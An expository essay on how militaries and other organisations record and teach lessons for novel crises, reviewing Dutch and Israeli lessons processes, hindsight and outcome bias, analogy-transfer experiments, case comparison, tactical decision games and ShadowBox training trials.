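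The Netherlands had sent troops on a UN mission to the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s and had run a formal lessons process since 2005, but several officers said that "we forgot how to work with the UN". They gave practical reasons for ignoring the process. Tours lasted about six months, so an officer who proposed a change would be gone before it took effect. Commanders short of staff made someone who already had another job the lessons officer. Promotion did not depend on contributing lessons. All eight commanders interviewed thought that officers handed over carefully to their successors but that the institution did not respond, and one did not know whether anybody at headquarters read his final report. A senior officer said that only a few of the hundreds of staff officers who had served abroad had ever been interviewed.

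Dyson and colleagues conclude that these habits harmed the mission. Their interviews support that conclusion less well than their explanation of why people avoided the process. The mission also lacked equipment and suffered from disputes that better records might not have settled, and the researchers had no similar mission with a working lessons process for comparison. One of the three is a Dutch army officer, which probably helped them understand the answers but also gives him a stake in the subject.

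Two of their findings are more hopeful. Learning worked well in tactical training, where observers moved between units, checked whether soldiers were applying lessons and arranged corrections. Before they left, young officers had heard many war stories from veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan. Most said the stories had not primed them to look for a fight, and commanders found that they could adapt to work centred on the local population, though some team leaders needed firm direction.

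### Passing lessons on in person

The Israeli army passed on the lesson of the carrier attack without waiting for a database entry to go through a headquarters. Hours after the attack, another unit spotted a militant trying the same thing. According to Spencer, the army then stopped fighting for 24 hours across several brigades so that everyone from brigade commanders to squad leaders could hear what had happened and change how they got out of their vehicles.

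It relied on *learning officers*, whose only job was to collect lessons at the front and pass them on. At the start of the war there were about ten, all reservists, and the army increased the number to around 150, with officers assigned to individual battalions. They compared notes, often at the end of each day. Commanders were overwhelmed with messages marked urgent, so a learning officer would deliver the most important lessons in person, often to a commander who already knew and trusted the officer. Less pressing lessons went out on a single printed page, in a white bag that came with the fresh food, since meals were among the few times soldiers could stop and read.

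Spencer visited Israel and Gaza five times during the war and spoke to commanders, learning officers and troops. He is convinced that the system saved lives, but he gives no casualty figures from before and after the change and doesn't compare units with and without learning officers. Sapir's *What the Pentagon Can Learn from the IDF* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of closer cooperation between the two armies, also credits the Israelis with learning during operations instead of leaving it to postwar analysis. *Why Do Militaries Struggle to Learn?*, an article in the IDF's own journal, is more critical of armies in general. It lists wars whose lessons the Americans failed to absorb, including the British campaign in Malaya, the French ones in Indochina and Algeria, and their own in Vietnam. The Israeli army itself had to revive the learning officer, an idea from its 2006 war in Lebanon.

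Speed matters because the enemy is learning too, as the Israeli journal points out. The enemy may design next month's ambush to exploit the drill that defeats this month's. The war in Ukraine has shown this clearly. Ryan (2025), a retired Australian general, describes adaptation as happening at many levels, in many organisations and in several regions at once, a pace that no single chain of approvals could match. Tull and Dyson, who co-wrote the Dutch study, published a case study with Yuriy Pashchuk in 2024 on what they call rapid-cycle learning in Ukrainian bomb disposal. Their wider project covered Estonia, the Netherlands and Ukraine in 71 interviews. A University of Greenwich summary reports that informal learning was dominant but fragile.

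In the Dutch case, an officer who had been second-in-command on one rotation and lead planner on a later one left the army and took his knowledge with him. Helicopter maintenance teams built a good database of their own, but the central process never connected it with the others. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US Army's lessons centre sent some deployed units liaison officers, whose role was similar to that of learning officers. Spencer reports that war budgets paid for these posts and that most of them disappeared when the funding ended.

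Word of mouth also has fewer safeguards. A commander who trusts the source will act on a warning quickly, whether or not it is correct, and nobody in a 24-hour cycle has time to test the remedy. The main advantage of word of mouth in unfamiliar situations, which Spencer does not discuss, may be that a listener can ask what the alley looked like, or what made the other unit suspicious, and so get details that a form leaves out. A learning officer's conversations help the next battalion, but somebody facing a crisis in ten years will have only what was written down.

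### How an accurate record can mislead

An accurate record can still teach the wrong lesson, because the writer usually knows the outcome. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People who were told that a particular outcome had happened rated it as more likely than people who weren't told, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. An officer who writes about the carriers after the attack will find it hard not to describe the halts as obviously dangerous. Readers will then wonder how anybody could have missed the danger, and overestimate their own chances of spotting the next one.

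*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave people the same facts about the risks of a surgeon's decision to operate on a man with a heart condition. People rated the decision more highly if they heard that the patient had lived. The soldiers in Gaza may have had good reasons to stay behind armour, and if nobody had fired, a report might have praised their discipline. A lessons form makes the bias worse by requiring a root cause, which a writer can nearly always find after a disaster.

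Investigators can correct for some of this by asking what else could have happened, as the NTSB did with simulator trials after Flight 232, but few military observations are tested this way. Without the trials, the NTSB's report could easily have presented steering by throttle as a dependable technique.

People also write with their own reputations in mind. In the Dutch study, junior officers described commanders who wanted large operations for the sake of having achieved something. An experienced officer thought that the head of the intelligence unit wrote for the Dutch head of mission rather than the UN force commander because it was better for his career. A Dutch general said that when the military proposed a mission to parliament, it wrote what politicians would like to read. A final report can truthfully describe the patrols carried out and the obstacles overcome, yet leave out whether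 the patrols were useful.

Some failures never enter the record. The Dutch lessons office passed very little to NATO because its staff feared "showing all our laundry". Garcia de Paredes uses the same image to explain why commanders seldom share embarrassing observations on a database that names whoever submitted them. In 2003 an American team gained access to the headquarters running the invasion of Iraq only after the team's leaders promised to work solely for that headquarters, which limited what other commands could learn. Because readers cannot see what was left out, they cannot tell whether a subject has a thousand entries because it causes many problems or because it is safe to complain about. A subject with no entries may be the one people are most afraid to raise.

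Anonymity reduces embarrassment but makes it hard to ask follow-up questions. As a compromise, a lessons office could keep the writer's name and pass on questions without revealing it. Frankness also depends on whether contributors hear back, since the Dutch officers who heard nothing largely stopped contributing.

### What a usable record should contain

None of these evaluations compared one form of record with another, so any advice on which form to use is an inference from what existing records lose. A record meant for situations that do not repeat should describe events as they looked to the people involved, including the signs they noticed, what they expected, the choices they saw and their doubts. The outcome should come afterwards, so that readers can decide for themselves before they learn it. An account of similar occasions that ended harmlessly would guard against outcome bias.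 The record should also give the cause as a relation between things, include any rival explanation, and say where the advice would be wrong. It needs a date and a note on whether anybody has tested the remedy.

All of this has to be short. The Navy crews in the 1995 audit had no time to search long files, and the Israeli soldiers read a single page over a meal. The entry below uses Spencer's account of the attack on the carrier. Its questions mark gaps in that account that an interviewer could have filled at the time, and its limits on the advice are inferences.

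| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | Gaza, late 2023. Infantry in armoured carriers follow a tank or bulldozer through city streets and have to wait while it clears the way. |
| What the soldiers noticed and expected | Unknown. Did anyone see movement above the column? Did they trust the vehicle's protection system to stop a rocket? |
| Choices and doubts | Stay inside, or get out during the halt. Did anyone suggest getting out, and what was the argument against it? |
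| Decision | They stayed inside. |
| Outcome | An attacker fired a rocket-propelled grenade from close by and above, and eleven soldiers died. Hours later another unit spotted a militant trying the same thing. |
| Similar occasions without harm | Unknown. How many times had columns waited like this before anyone attacked? |
| Likely cause | Waiting gave attackers time to approach a full vehicle, and they had learned how to get past its protection. |
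| Rival explanation | The protection system was the main weakness, and a moving carrier would have been just as vulnerable. |
| Change | Soldiers no longer sit in a waiting carrier before getting out. |
| Where this could be wrong | Streets where snipers, mines or shellfire are a greater danger than rockets, or an enemy who has learned to wait for soldiers to get out. |
| Status | Several brigades adopted the change within a day. Spencer reports no check on whether it reduced losses. |

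## Choosing cases and comparing them

A training class has time for only two or three of the thousands of incidents in an archive. Someone must decide whether to show disasters or successes, whether to teach a rule or the events behind it, and whether to study one case thoroughly or compare several. Psychologists have run experiments, most of them small, on each of these choices. The most important finding for novel crises, from research on students solving a medical puzzle, is that people who know a useful case often fail to think of it when they need it.

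### Disasters or successes

Accident reports and war stories mostly describe things that went wrong. Joung, Hesketh and Neal (2006), in *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance*, tested whether that is the right emphasis. They studied 59 experienced firefighters training for incident command, the job of directing the whole response at a fire. One group studied stories based on real events in which the commander made errors that had severe consequences. The other group studied versions in which the commander handled the same incidents without errors.

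The results gave "some support" to the idea that other people's errors teach more than their successes, but the study's design is a reason for caution. With 59 people in two groups, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large difference. Both groups read stories, so the comparison cannot show that either kind is better than none. Stories of fires that go badly wrong are also more gripping, so the firefighters may have paid them more attention.

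There is still reason to expect some advantage from studying failures. Klein's fire commanders check a plan by imagining how it might fail, and a story of failure, unlike a story of success, shows how a sensible-looking action can go wrong.

Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino found a similar pattern in working surgeons in 2013. They had ten years of data on 71 heart surgeons, who used a new technology in more than 6,500 operations. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from other surgeons' failures than from other surgeons' successes. The researchers attributed this to people's tendency to blame circumstances for their own failures and look no further, but to look for the mistake when someone else fails.

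This is better evidence than a classroom exercise, because real patients were involved and the surgeons did not know they were in a study of learning. But hospital data cannot show how a surgeon found out about a colleague's failure. The surgeon may have talked to the colleague, who could answer questions, rather than read about the case. The surgeons were also repeating the same operation, which is near transfer.

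Neither study tested a crisis in which the right response had changed. People learn from stories of failure what to avoid, but in a new situation the action they avoid may be the right one.

### Rules and remembered examples

A trainee who gives the right answer at the end of a course may have learned a rule or may have copied the answer from a similar case they remember. An examiner cannot tell which from one answer. The difference matters in a novel crisis because people who rely on a rule go wrong when they meet an exception to it, and those who rely on a remembered case go wrong when the new situation only looks like the old one.

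Neal, Godley and colleagues (2006), in *An examination of learning processes during critical incident training*, tried to separate the use of rules from the use of remembered examples. They borrowed the process dissociation procedure from the memory researcher Larry Jacoby, which compares tests where two mental processes lead to the same answer with tests where they conflict. Here, R is the probability that a trainee applies the rule, and E is the probability that a trainee who does not apply the rule answers from a remembered case.

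- If the rule and the remembered case lead to the same answer, the trainee gives that answer with probability R + (1 − R)E.
- If they lead to different answers, the trainee gives the remembered case's answer only when the rule has dropped out, with probability (1 − R)E.

R, the proportion of the time that trainees rely on the rule, is the rate at which they give the remembered case's answer when the rule leads to the same answer, minus the rate when it does not. Dividing the second rate by (1 − R) gives E, the probability that a remembered case supplies the answer when they do not rely on the rule. If the two rates are 80 and 30 percent, R is 0.5 and E is 0.6. The calculation assumes that the two processes work independently and that trainees follow the rule when both are available, which may not be true of a frightened person in a hurry.

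In their first two experiments, Neal and colleagues found that trainees used both rules and remembered cases. Different features of the training affected the two processes, so a course designer has some control over the balance between them.

In the third experiment, the researchers wanted trainees to use a decision rule flexibly, so they taught them in general terms about the kinds of conditions in which it does not apply, then tested them on exceptions. The instruction made the trainees fixate on the conditions it mentioned, and they became worse at spotting others. Suppose a trainer teaches crews to fight a certain kind of fire from inside the building unless the roof is weak or there is a gas leak. The crews would then check the roof and the gas, find nothing wrong, and go in without noticing a stack of chemical drums.

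This is a problem for the last section's sample entry on the carrier attack, because a reader may check only for the dangers listed under "Where this could be wrong". The row on the likely cause may be the better safeguard, since a soldier who knows why a rule works has some way to judge a danger that nobody listed.

Teaching a rule without examples has some value. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing*, a study of training against common errors of judgement, cites experiments in which people learned the law of large numbers, the principle that small samples are unreliable. Afterwards they reasoned better about slot machines, lotteries and athletes' performance. The study suggests that they probably did not rely on the abstract rule alone, and that concrete examples may also have helped. A larger problem, according to the study, is that people who have learned a strategy must still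 recognise when to use it.

### The fortress and the tumour

The classic experiments on recognising such occasions come from the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak. For *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), they gave students a puzzle by an earlier psychologist, Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither. How can the doctor destroy the tumour and spare the tissue? One good answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour, where their effects add up.

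Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the centre of a country. Many roads lead out from the fortress, all mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the mines. The general needs his whole army to take the fortress, so he divides it into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them converge on the fortress at the same time.

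The army corresponds to the rays and the fortress to the tumour. The match isn't perfect, because the mines would destroy the army itself, whereas strong rays would destroy the tissue they pass through, but it is close enough to suggest the answer. The table shows how many students found the answer in four of the five experiments, including a few who gave incomplete versions.

| What the students had | Did anyone tell them it might help? | Found the answer |
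|---|---|---|
| No story | No story to mention | 8% of 50 |
| The fortress story, open in front of them | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| A story about a parade with the same solution, open in front of them | Yes | 49% of 45 |
| Their own idea of dividing the general's army | Yes | 41% of 22 |
| The fortress story, memorised along with two others | Yes | 92% of 12 |
| The fortress story, memorised along with two others | No | 20% of 15 |
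| The fortress story alone, memorised | No | 41% of 17 |
| The fortress story alone, memorised after a first try at the puzzle | No | 35% of 20 |

The story helped students a great deal when they had a hint. The parade story shows that the problem in a story matters as well as the solution. In that version, the country, roads and fortress are the same and the general sends his troops down the roads in the same way, but he does it to stage a parade that will impress a dictator. Fewer of the students who read this version carried the solution over. This counts against lessons systems that pass on a remedy without the situation it came from.

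Students who worked out the general's move for themselves did worse on the tumour puzzle than students who read it. Forty-five students read only the general's problem and had to suggest what he might do. Of the 22 who thought of dividing the army, nine solved the tumour puzzle, compared with three of the other 23. Gick and Holyoak suggest that the good idea got lost among the three or so that each student wrote down, or that some students' versions left out the need for the groups of soldiers to arrive at the same time.

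Students who read the fortress story also offered fewer other ideas, an average of 1.17 besides the one it suggested, against 2.12 for students with no story. Among those with no story, 28 percent thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2 percent of the fortress readers. The more a story helped students towards its own solution, the fewer solutions of this other kind they proposed. This does little harm if the story's solution works, but in a crisis where it does not, the reader has fewer alternatives.

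Two further results show how a case can lead people to a bad answer. In the first experiment, some students read a version in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of them then proposed some kind of operation to reach the tumour, which the puzzle had ruled out, though most students who suggested this thought it dubious. In the experiment where students invented their own plans for the general, 24 suggested sending small groups down one road, one after another. Ten of those students proposed spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with three of the other 21. This doesn't work, because the rays still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. The students were allowed to write down ideas they did not believe in, so some may have seen the flaw.

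### Knowing a case without thinking of it

The most striking comparison in the table is between two groups that had memorised the same three stories, in what they took to be a memory experiment, and then had a short break. One group read, along with the tumour puzzle, that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 92 percent solved the puzzle. The other group read the puzzle without that suggestion, and 20 percent solved it.

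Poor memory cannot explain the gap. The two groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its 43 elements. All 27 students remembered the roads radiating from the fortress, the detail that makes the general's plan possible. Yet 12 of the 15 students without a hint said it had never occurred to them to use the stories. Gick and Holyoak think that perhaps only one of the 15 noticed the parallel and used it.

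Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that the difference in success between people tested with and without a hint measures how often retrieval fails, because a hint removes most of the difficulty of retrieval. People given a hint still have to adapt the old solution, which can be difficult. For example, a general can split an army by giving an order, but a doctor who wants several weak rays may need several machines.

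The last experiment in the 1980 series left out the two irrelevant stories to make it easier for students to notice that the fortress story was relevant. Of the 17 students who read the story before trying the puzzle, seven solved it without a hint. Other students worked on the puzzle for ten minutes, read the story, and then went back to the puzzle, but they did no better. Across both groups, 43 percent solved the puzzle without a hint and 76 percent had solved it by the end, so many students could use the story but needed a hint to do so.

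A later replication in Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* again found that people with a hint did significantly better than people without one. Bauernschmidt compares the task to remembering to do something planned, such as passing on a message when a colleague walks in. A person can know the message perfectly and still forget to pass it on.

Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people sometimes notice analogies without help. They gave people insight problems, and later let them come across a cue that was analogous to a problem they had failed to solve. Although nobody pointed out the connection, people solved more problems after seeing such a cue than they typically did after an unrelated task. This result is more encouraging than the one for students who read the fortress story after trying the puzzle. Christensen and Schunn compared each person with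 their own usual performance, which may have revealed a benefit that Gick and Holyoak's small groups would have missed.

The similarity between two cases also affects whether people use one to help with the other. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), beginners in statistics, programming and word processing often use one example problem as a guide to another, but they do so much less often without prompting if the example comes from a different field and looks different. A pilot who has read about one hydraulic failure and then has another is in a position more like the statistics student's than that of someone who must apply a story about attacking a fortress to treating a tumour. A novel crisis lies somewhere between, and the more it differs in appearance from the recorded cases, the less a reader can count on remembering the one that would help.

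Transfer also weakens with time. In later experiments with the same puzzle, students who waited six minutes between the stories and the puzzle showed only weak transfer when the setting stayed the same, and none when it changed. An officer may read a report ten years before needing it, but has advantages the students lacked, such as knowing that the report is about the job. Still, the experiments do not support the common assumption that a person who has read and remembered a case will think of it in time.

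### Two cases side by side

If people remember a case by its surface features, one remedy is to get them to remember its structure too. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) first tried this with a single story. They asked people to summarise it, added a sentence stating the principle, or added a diagram of converging arrows, but none of these helped much. They then gave people two different stories with the same solution and asked how the stories were alike. People often described the general scheme without being asked for it, and the better their description, the more likely they were to solve the tumour puzzle. The sentence and the diagram did help a great deal when people had two stories.

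Part of this evidence is only a correlation, since people who write a good description of what two stories share may also be better at puzzles. But the same sentence and diagram helped only when people had two stories, which differences in ability cannot easily explain. This result fits Gentner's theory that lining up two cases makes their common relations stand out. It also means that a principle printed at the end of a single report may do little for readers, who need a second case to see what the principle is about.

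Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, studied a practical skill rather than puzzles. In three experiments, they used written cases to teach negotiation strategies to novices. Novices who compared cases did better than those who studied none. In the second experiment, everyone read the same two cases, and those who compared them did markedly better than those who studied them one after the other. In the third, learners received different amounts of help with the comparison, and those who got more help were more likely to use the strategy in a face-to-face negotiation.

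The second experiment is the most useful for trainers. Both groups had the same reading, so the advantage must have come from the instruction to compare, which takes almost no effort to add. In an ordinary course, students get cases one at a time, a week apart, and nobody asks them to compare the cases. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison during learning the best-established way to get people to transfer relations from one situation to another.

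In 2013, Louis Alfieri, Timothy Nokes-Malach and Christian Schunn pooled 57 experiments on comparing cases. On average, comparison beat other ways of studying by about half a standard deviation, so an average learner who compared cases would outscore roughly two thirds of those who studied in other ways. The benefit was larger when learners received the principle after comparing and when they took the test immediately. The second condition is a problem for crisis training, because a crisis may come long after the training.

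There is a little evidence on how long the effects of such training last. Aczel and colleagues taught people to see the analogies between different situations in which errors of judgement arise. Four weeks later, according to the review *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, people did slightly better on a combined score for four statistical errors, such as trusting a small sample, but not reliably better on any one of them. Whether the training affected their decisions elsewhere is unknown, because the researchers only asked them whether they remembered having decided something differently, which the review rightly doesn't accept as a test of transfer.

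The experiments with the tumour puzzle share another limit. The scheme that people drew from the stories was always the right one, so even a student who applied it without thinking would solve the puzzle. The experiments therefore did not test whether people would use a scheme where it does not belong, which is a large part of the danger in a novel crisis. To guard against this, a trainer could also pair cases that look alike but need different responses, such as McCormick's 1972 flight and Flight 232.

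### Many cases in changing company

Cognitive flexibility theory holds that one comparison is not enough and that learners should revisit the same cases alongside different ones. Spiro and colleagues tested this on students in the last two years of high school, using texts about the twentieth century. The cases included Freud's theory of unconscious motives, the uncertainty principle in physics, and mass production. These topics have little in common with emergencies, but the study's design is clean.

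The control group read the same text three times. It placed each case under one of three headings, such as irrationality and disorder, as an ordinary textbook would. The other group's text had no such headings. Instead, short commentaries linked pairs of cases, and both the pairs and the commentaries changed with each of the three readings. The researchers put the material from the commentaries into the introductions and summaries of the control group's text, so that both groups read the same content.

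On a test of what the text said, the control group, which read the textbook version, improved by 83 percent over its score before the reading, and the group with changing pairs improved by 42 percent. But on the transfer test, the group with changing pairs gained 129 percent and the control group 28 percent. A school that judged by ordinary exams would therefore have concluded that students learned more from the textbook version.

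The transfer test was odd because students had to remember the gist of new quotations from writers on the twentieth century, but didn't have to make any decisions. Someone who understands the period better should find such quotations easier to take in and remember. Percentage gains can also mislead, since a group that starts from a low score can double it with a few more right answers. Similar experiments by the same team found the same pattern, but the differences were often small. The researchers think the method needs more time and more cases than a short experiment allows. That is plausible, but it is also a convenient way to explain the small differences.

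In *Hypertext learning environments, cognitive flexibility, and the transfer of complex knowledge*, Jacobson and Spiro (1993) applied the method in a computer program about the effects of technology on society. Again, students who used a more conventional program remembered more facts, while those who used the program with linked and rearranged cases were better at applying what they knew to new situations. Spiro devised the theory and took part in both tests, so an independent test would carry more weight.

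The split between scores on taught material and the ability to handle new situations matters even if one doubts the size of the effect. Most training courses end with a test on that material, and the easiest way to raise those scores is to present the cases neatly under headings. A trainer who wants people to cope with something new may have to accept lower scores on that test.

### A trial with infantry lieutenants

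The US Army came closer than the puzzle experiments did to testing contrasting cases on people who would have to use them. *Training Platoon Leader Adaptive Thinking Skills in a Classroom Setting* (Pleban, Vaughn and colleagues, 2011) describes a one-day course based on an idea from the education researchers Daniel Schwartz and John Bransford. Learners first struggle with several problems that differ in important ways, then hear a lecture that explains the differences. The lecture should mean more to them because they have already worked on the problems.

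The participants were second lieutenants who had just finished the infantry's basic officer course. Each worked alone, writing orders for a platoon in Baghdad. The platoon was to secure a mosque while the rest of the company cleared an area with a bomb-making site. New orders then shifted the aim from the place to the people who knew how to make the bombs. A second change sent the platoon after an experienced bomb-maker at night, with a squad of Iraqi soldiers who lacked night-vision goggles. A lieutenant who understood the changes would have to revise the plan each time, for example by working out how to search people leaving the area or how to use the Iraqi squad in the dark.

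In the transfer test, the lieutenants planned a different kind of mission, securing a marketplace. The experimental group heard the lecture between the two changes of orders. The instructor explained how the first change differed from the original mission and what the differences meant for a plan. The control group did the same exercises but heard the lecture only after the marketplace task.

The study had 42 lieutenants, 32 in the experimental group and ten in the control group. The report's summary mistakenly gives 42 as the size of the experimental group. Some of the 32 dropped out or did not hand in their work, so the researchers could compare only 26 on the second change of orders and 23 on the market task. All ten in the control group finished.

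Two veterans, each with more than twenty years' service, rated the plans from 1 to 5 on use of available resources, attention to the commander's purpose, anticipation of the enemy's reactions, and use of the terrain. After the researchers adjusted for the lieutenants' earlier scores, both groups averaged 1.58 on the second change. On the market task, the control group averaged 1.36 and the lecture group 1.31. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = .967 and p = .737). The control group found the training more useful, rating it 4.20 out of 5, compared with 3.41 in the group that heard the lecture at the planned point.

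Both groups worked through the same contrasting missions, so the trial tested only the lecture, and its result is not evidence against using contrasting cases. Testing the cases would require a third group that spent the same amount of time planning a single mission or several very similar ones.

Even as a test of the lecture, the trial was weak. The researchers did not assign people at random. The ten control lieutenants took part on one day in a conference room, and the others two days later in a classroom three times as full. With only ten controls, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The ratings were also a poor measure. On the market task, the four scores for each plan agreed much less than researchers normally require (a reliability of .45), and most plans scored near the bottom of the scale. The raters were told to judge the lieutenants as beginners and not to expect scores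 of 4 or 5.

The researchers mainly blamed the timetable, since eight hours left little room for the repeated, varied practice they think adaptability needs. That may be right, but most military courses have the same limit, so a method that only works with more time is of limited use to the people who asked for it. In both groups, about nine in ten ratings were the same after the second change of orders as after the first, so even the control group's extra round of practice brought almost no improvement. When the mission changed from a raid to guarding a market, in the same city and on the same day, average scores fell by 18 percent in the control group and 15 percent in the other. Some of that drop may be due to the format, because the market task required answers to questions instead of a full set of orders.

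## Making decisions inside recorded cases and checking them against experts

Someone who reads a case from beginning to end never has to decide anything. They learn what the commander did and how it turned out, and can easily believe they would have done as well or better. Some trainers therefore stop the story just before a decision, make the reader commit to an answer, and then show what experienced people chose and why. This supplies part of the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein think intuition needs. But the feedback consists of other people's opinions, so the reader still doesn't find out what their own choice would have led to.

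### Stopping the story

*The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) traces the idea back to 1950, when Benjamin Bloom and Lois Broder studied how college students dealt with hard multiple-choice questions. Weak students skipped a question or guessed when they didn't know the answer, while strong students ruled out options and used whatever related knowledge they had. Bloom and Broder gave the weak students records of strong students thinking aloud, without any advice on what to copy. The weak students worked out the differences for themselves, and their scores rose.

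Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, used a similar approach to prepare firefighters for unusual events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. His scenarios stop at several points, and each time the trainee ranks three to six options and writes down their reasons. The options may be actions, goals to put first, signs to watch or information to ask for. The trainee then sees how a panel of experts ranked them, with a summary of the experts' reasons and a minority view if they could not agree. Gary Klein, who had studied the fire commanders, and Hintze developed this into a method called ShadowBox. The name comes from the small box in which trainees write, which forces them to decide what matters most.

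The carrier attack in Gaza can illustrate how to turn a record into an exercise of this kind. In this version, the details of the halt, the experts and the trainees are invented. The trainee reads that they command an infantry squad in an armoured carrier on a street lined with apartment blocks. A bulldozer ahead needs ten minutes to clear the way, and nobody has fired at the column all day.

| What should the squad do? | Experts' ranking | First trainee | Second trainee |
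|---|---|---|---|
| Get everyone out now and behind cover | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Send out a few soldiers to watch the windows above, and keep the rest inside | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Back up to a street that the unit has already cleared | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Keep everyone inside until the bulldozer finishes | 4 | 4 | 2 |

An *expert-match score* measures how closely the trainee's ranking agrees with the panel's. Klein and Borders use a simple version that counts only first choices, so a trainee whose first choice matches the panel's on two of a scenario's four decisions scores 50 percent. On the decision above, the second trainee scores 100 percent and the first scores 0.

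A trainer could instead compare the whole rankings by adding up the differences between the experts' rank for each option, eᵢ, and the trainee's, tᵢ:

D = Σ|eᵢ − tᵢ|

With four options, D cannot exceed 8, so 100 × (1 − D/8) gives a score out of 100. The first trainee differs from the experts by one place on two options (D = 2) and scores 75. The second differs by two places on two options (D = 4) and scores 50. The two methods therefore give different answers about which trainee is closer to the experts.

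Neither score reflects trainees' reasons. Suppose the experts wrote that a carrier standing still gives attackers time to get close and above it. The first trainee wrote that somebody had to see the upper floors before everyone climbed out, and the second that the squad could set off faster if it was already on foot. The second trainee made the experts' first choice without noticing the danger, and would probably make the same choice on a street covered by snipers. Klein and Borders regard the score mainly as a way to get trainees interested. They think people learn by comparing their reasons with the experts' and writing down what they missed that the experts noticed.

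### Tactical decision games

Soldiers have long done similar exercises in groups. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian army in the nineteenth century, visited military academies to give students a problem and then guide their discussion. In the modern *tactical decision game*, players get a short scenario, then decide and give orders under time pressure. According to Commoncog's *Why Tactical Decision Games Work*, John Schmitt developed the form for the US Marine Corps more than thirty years ago, and all the Corps' schools still use it. The *Marine Corps Gazette* prints games and publishes the best replies the following month. Authors often make up the scenarios, but a trainer can build one from a real incident.

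In one example, the player leads a reconnaissance platoon of four light armoured vehicles and two assault guns, sent far ahead of the main force to find the enemy and give early warning. At a road junction, the player gets out to look and sees at least eight enemy vehicles about 1,500 metres away, which will arrive in less than ten minutes. Attack helicopters would take 20 minutes to come and the neighbouring platoons 30, so the player has to act without them.

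The facilitator reads all this aloud, and players cannot go back over a sentence they missed. They ask questions for about fifteen minutes. Then the facilitator calls on someone by name to give their orders, and asks for their reasoning only afterwards. Anyone who objects may have to give orders next. Nobody may just watch, and rank does not count. When the facilitator hears a promising order, they move the story on to a new development.

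Commoncog argues that players improve because they hear what others are noticing. One player wonders whether the column will turn towards the platoon or away from it, and another points out that the orders are more urgent than the report to headquarters. Commoncog calls such ideas fragments, which players can later use to understand situations they have never seen. This is close to Spiro's theory that people assemble responses from pieces of many cases. The claim is plausible, but Commoncog supports it with the experience of people who run and play the games, not with a trial. The "best" decision usually comes from skilled players in earlier sessions, but in a new scenario it is whatever the group agrees on. Beginners could agree on a bad plan and remember it as the lesson, so Commoncog recommends having at least one skilled player present.

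Most sessions produce a discussion but no score. *Using Tactical Decision Games as a Cognitive Assessment and Development Tool* (Biggs and Anderson, 2025) describes five ways to evaluate players, from the simplest to the most demanding. The last column shows how each applies to the reconnaissance game.

| Method | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | An instructor shows beginners how to write an order. Nobody scores the quality of their tactics. | The instructor walks through a finished order and explains the map symbols. |
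| Checkbox | The instructor counts how many of the necessary parts the player's order contains. | An order that covers seven of ten items, but forgets the assault guns, scores 70 percent. |
| Expert matching | The player chooses or ranks options, and the instructor compares the answer with the experts'. | The player ranks withdrawing, hiding and ambushing the column. |
| Cognitive probing | The instructor changes the situation or asks open questions about it. | What if the enemy has air support? Suppose the plan has already failed: what went wrong? |
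| Expert debate | Experienced players answer the same problem and argue about their plans. | One officer defends an ambush and another defends pulling back. |

Biggs and Anderson think trainers should take learners through the methods in order. Many trainers now go straight to expert debate, which leaves beginners to guess the general principle behind one person's solution. For expert matching, they recommend starting with scenarios where the experts agree and asking only for the best option. Learners can later rank the options and work on cases where the experts disagree.

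Cognitive probing comes closest of the five to preparing people for a novel crisis, because the instructor can change the situation until the original answer is wrong. Expert matching is limited because the best a learner can do is agree completely with the panel. Biggs and Anderson also warn that a learner can confidently give a good answer without understanding its context, as the second trainee did in the carrier exercise.

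Someone must also decide who counts as an expert. Instructors are the easy choice, but Biggs and Anderson point out that some of the best experts on a subject as new as drone warfare may be people who have fought in Ukraine. For an emergency that nobody has faced, a panel could offer only its best guesses.

Biggs and Anderson expect decision games to help most with recognising familiar patterns and following rules. They think creative and analytical decisions, which matter most when patterns and rules fail, may be harder to improve, although other research suggests that training can make people more flexible. They found only "scant evidence" that the games develop thinking skills, and they consider it an open question whether any gains carry over to real combat.

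### The ShadowBox trials

ShadowBox has more data behind it. For a 2008 master's thesis, Hintze tested it on 29 fire officers in New York State who had become lieutenants within the past year. Fourteen worked through four scenarios in a day and saw the answers of a panel of New York City officers, each with at least 15 years' experience. The other 15 did the same scenarios without seeing the panel's answers. On the last scenario, the officers who had seen the answers averaged 86.9 for agreement with the panel, 18 percent higher than the others' 73.6 (p < .001).

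Hintze did not adjust for starting scores, so the first group may have been closer to the experts from the start. He also led the discussions, and the officers may have learned as much from an enthusiastic chief as from the panel's answers.

Klein and Borders wanted to know whether the method would work without a teacher. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid them to adapt it for soldiers and Marines. Many had done well in combat in Iraq and Afghanistan but had intimidated and angered civilians who might have cooperated. Klein's team interviewed 41 police officers and military personnel, most of them known for handling strangers well. The good ones stood out because they tried to gain people's trust throughout an encounter, as well as to stay safe and carry out the mission.

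The team wrote four scenarios about such encounters. In one, Marines have accidentally fired into a peaceful crowd and injured three children, and the trainee has to calm the situation. In another, the trainee takes control of a large Iraqi village with a militia that may be hostile. The trainee makes three or four decisions in each scenario.

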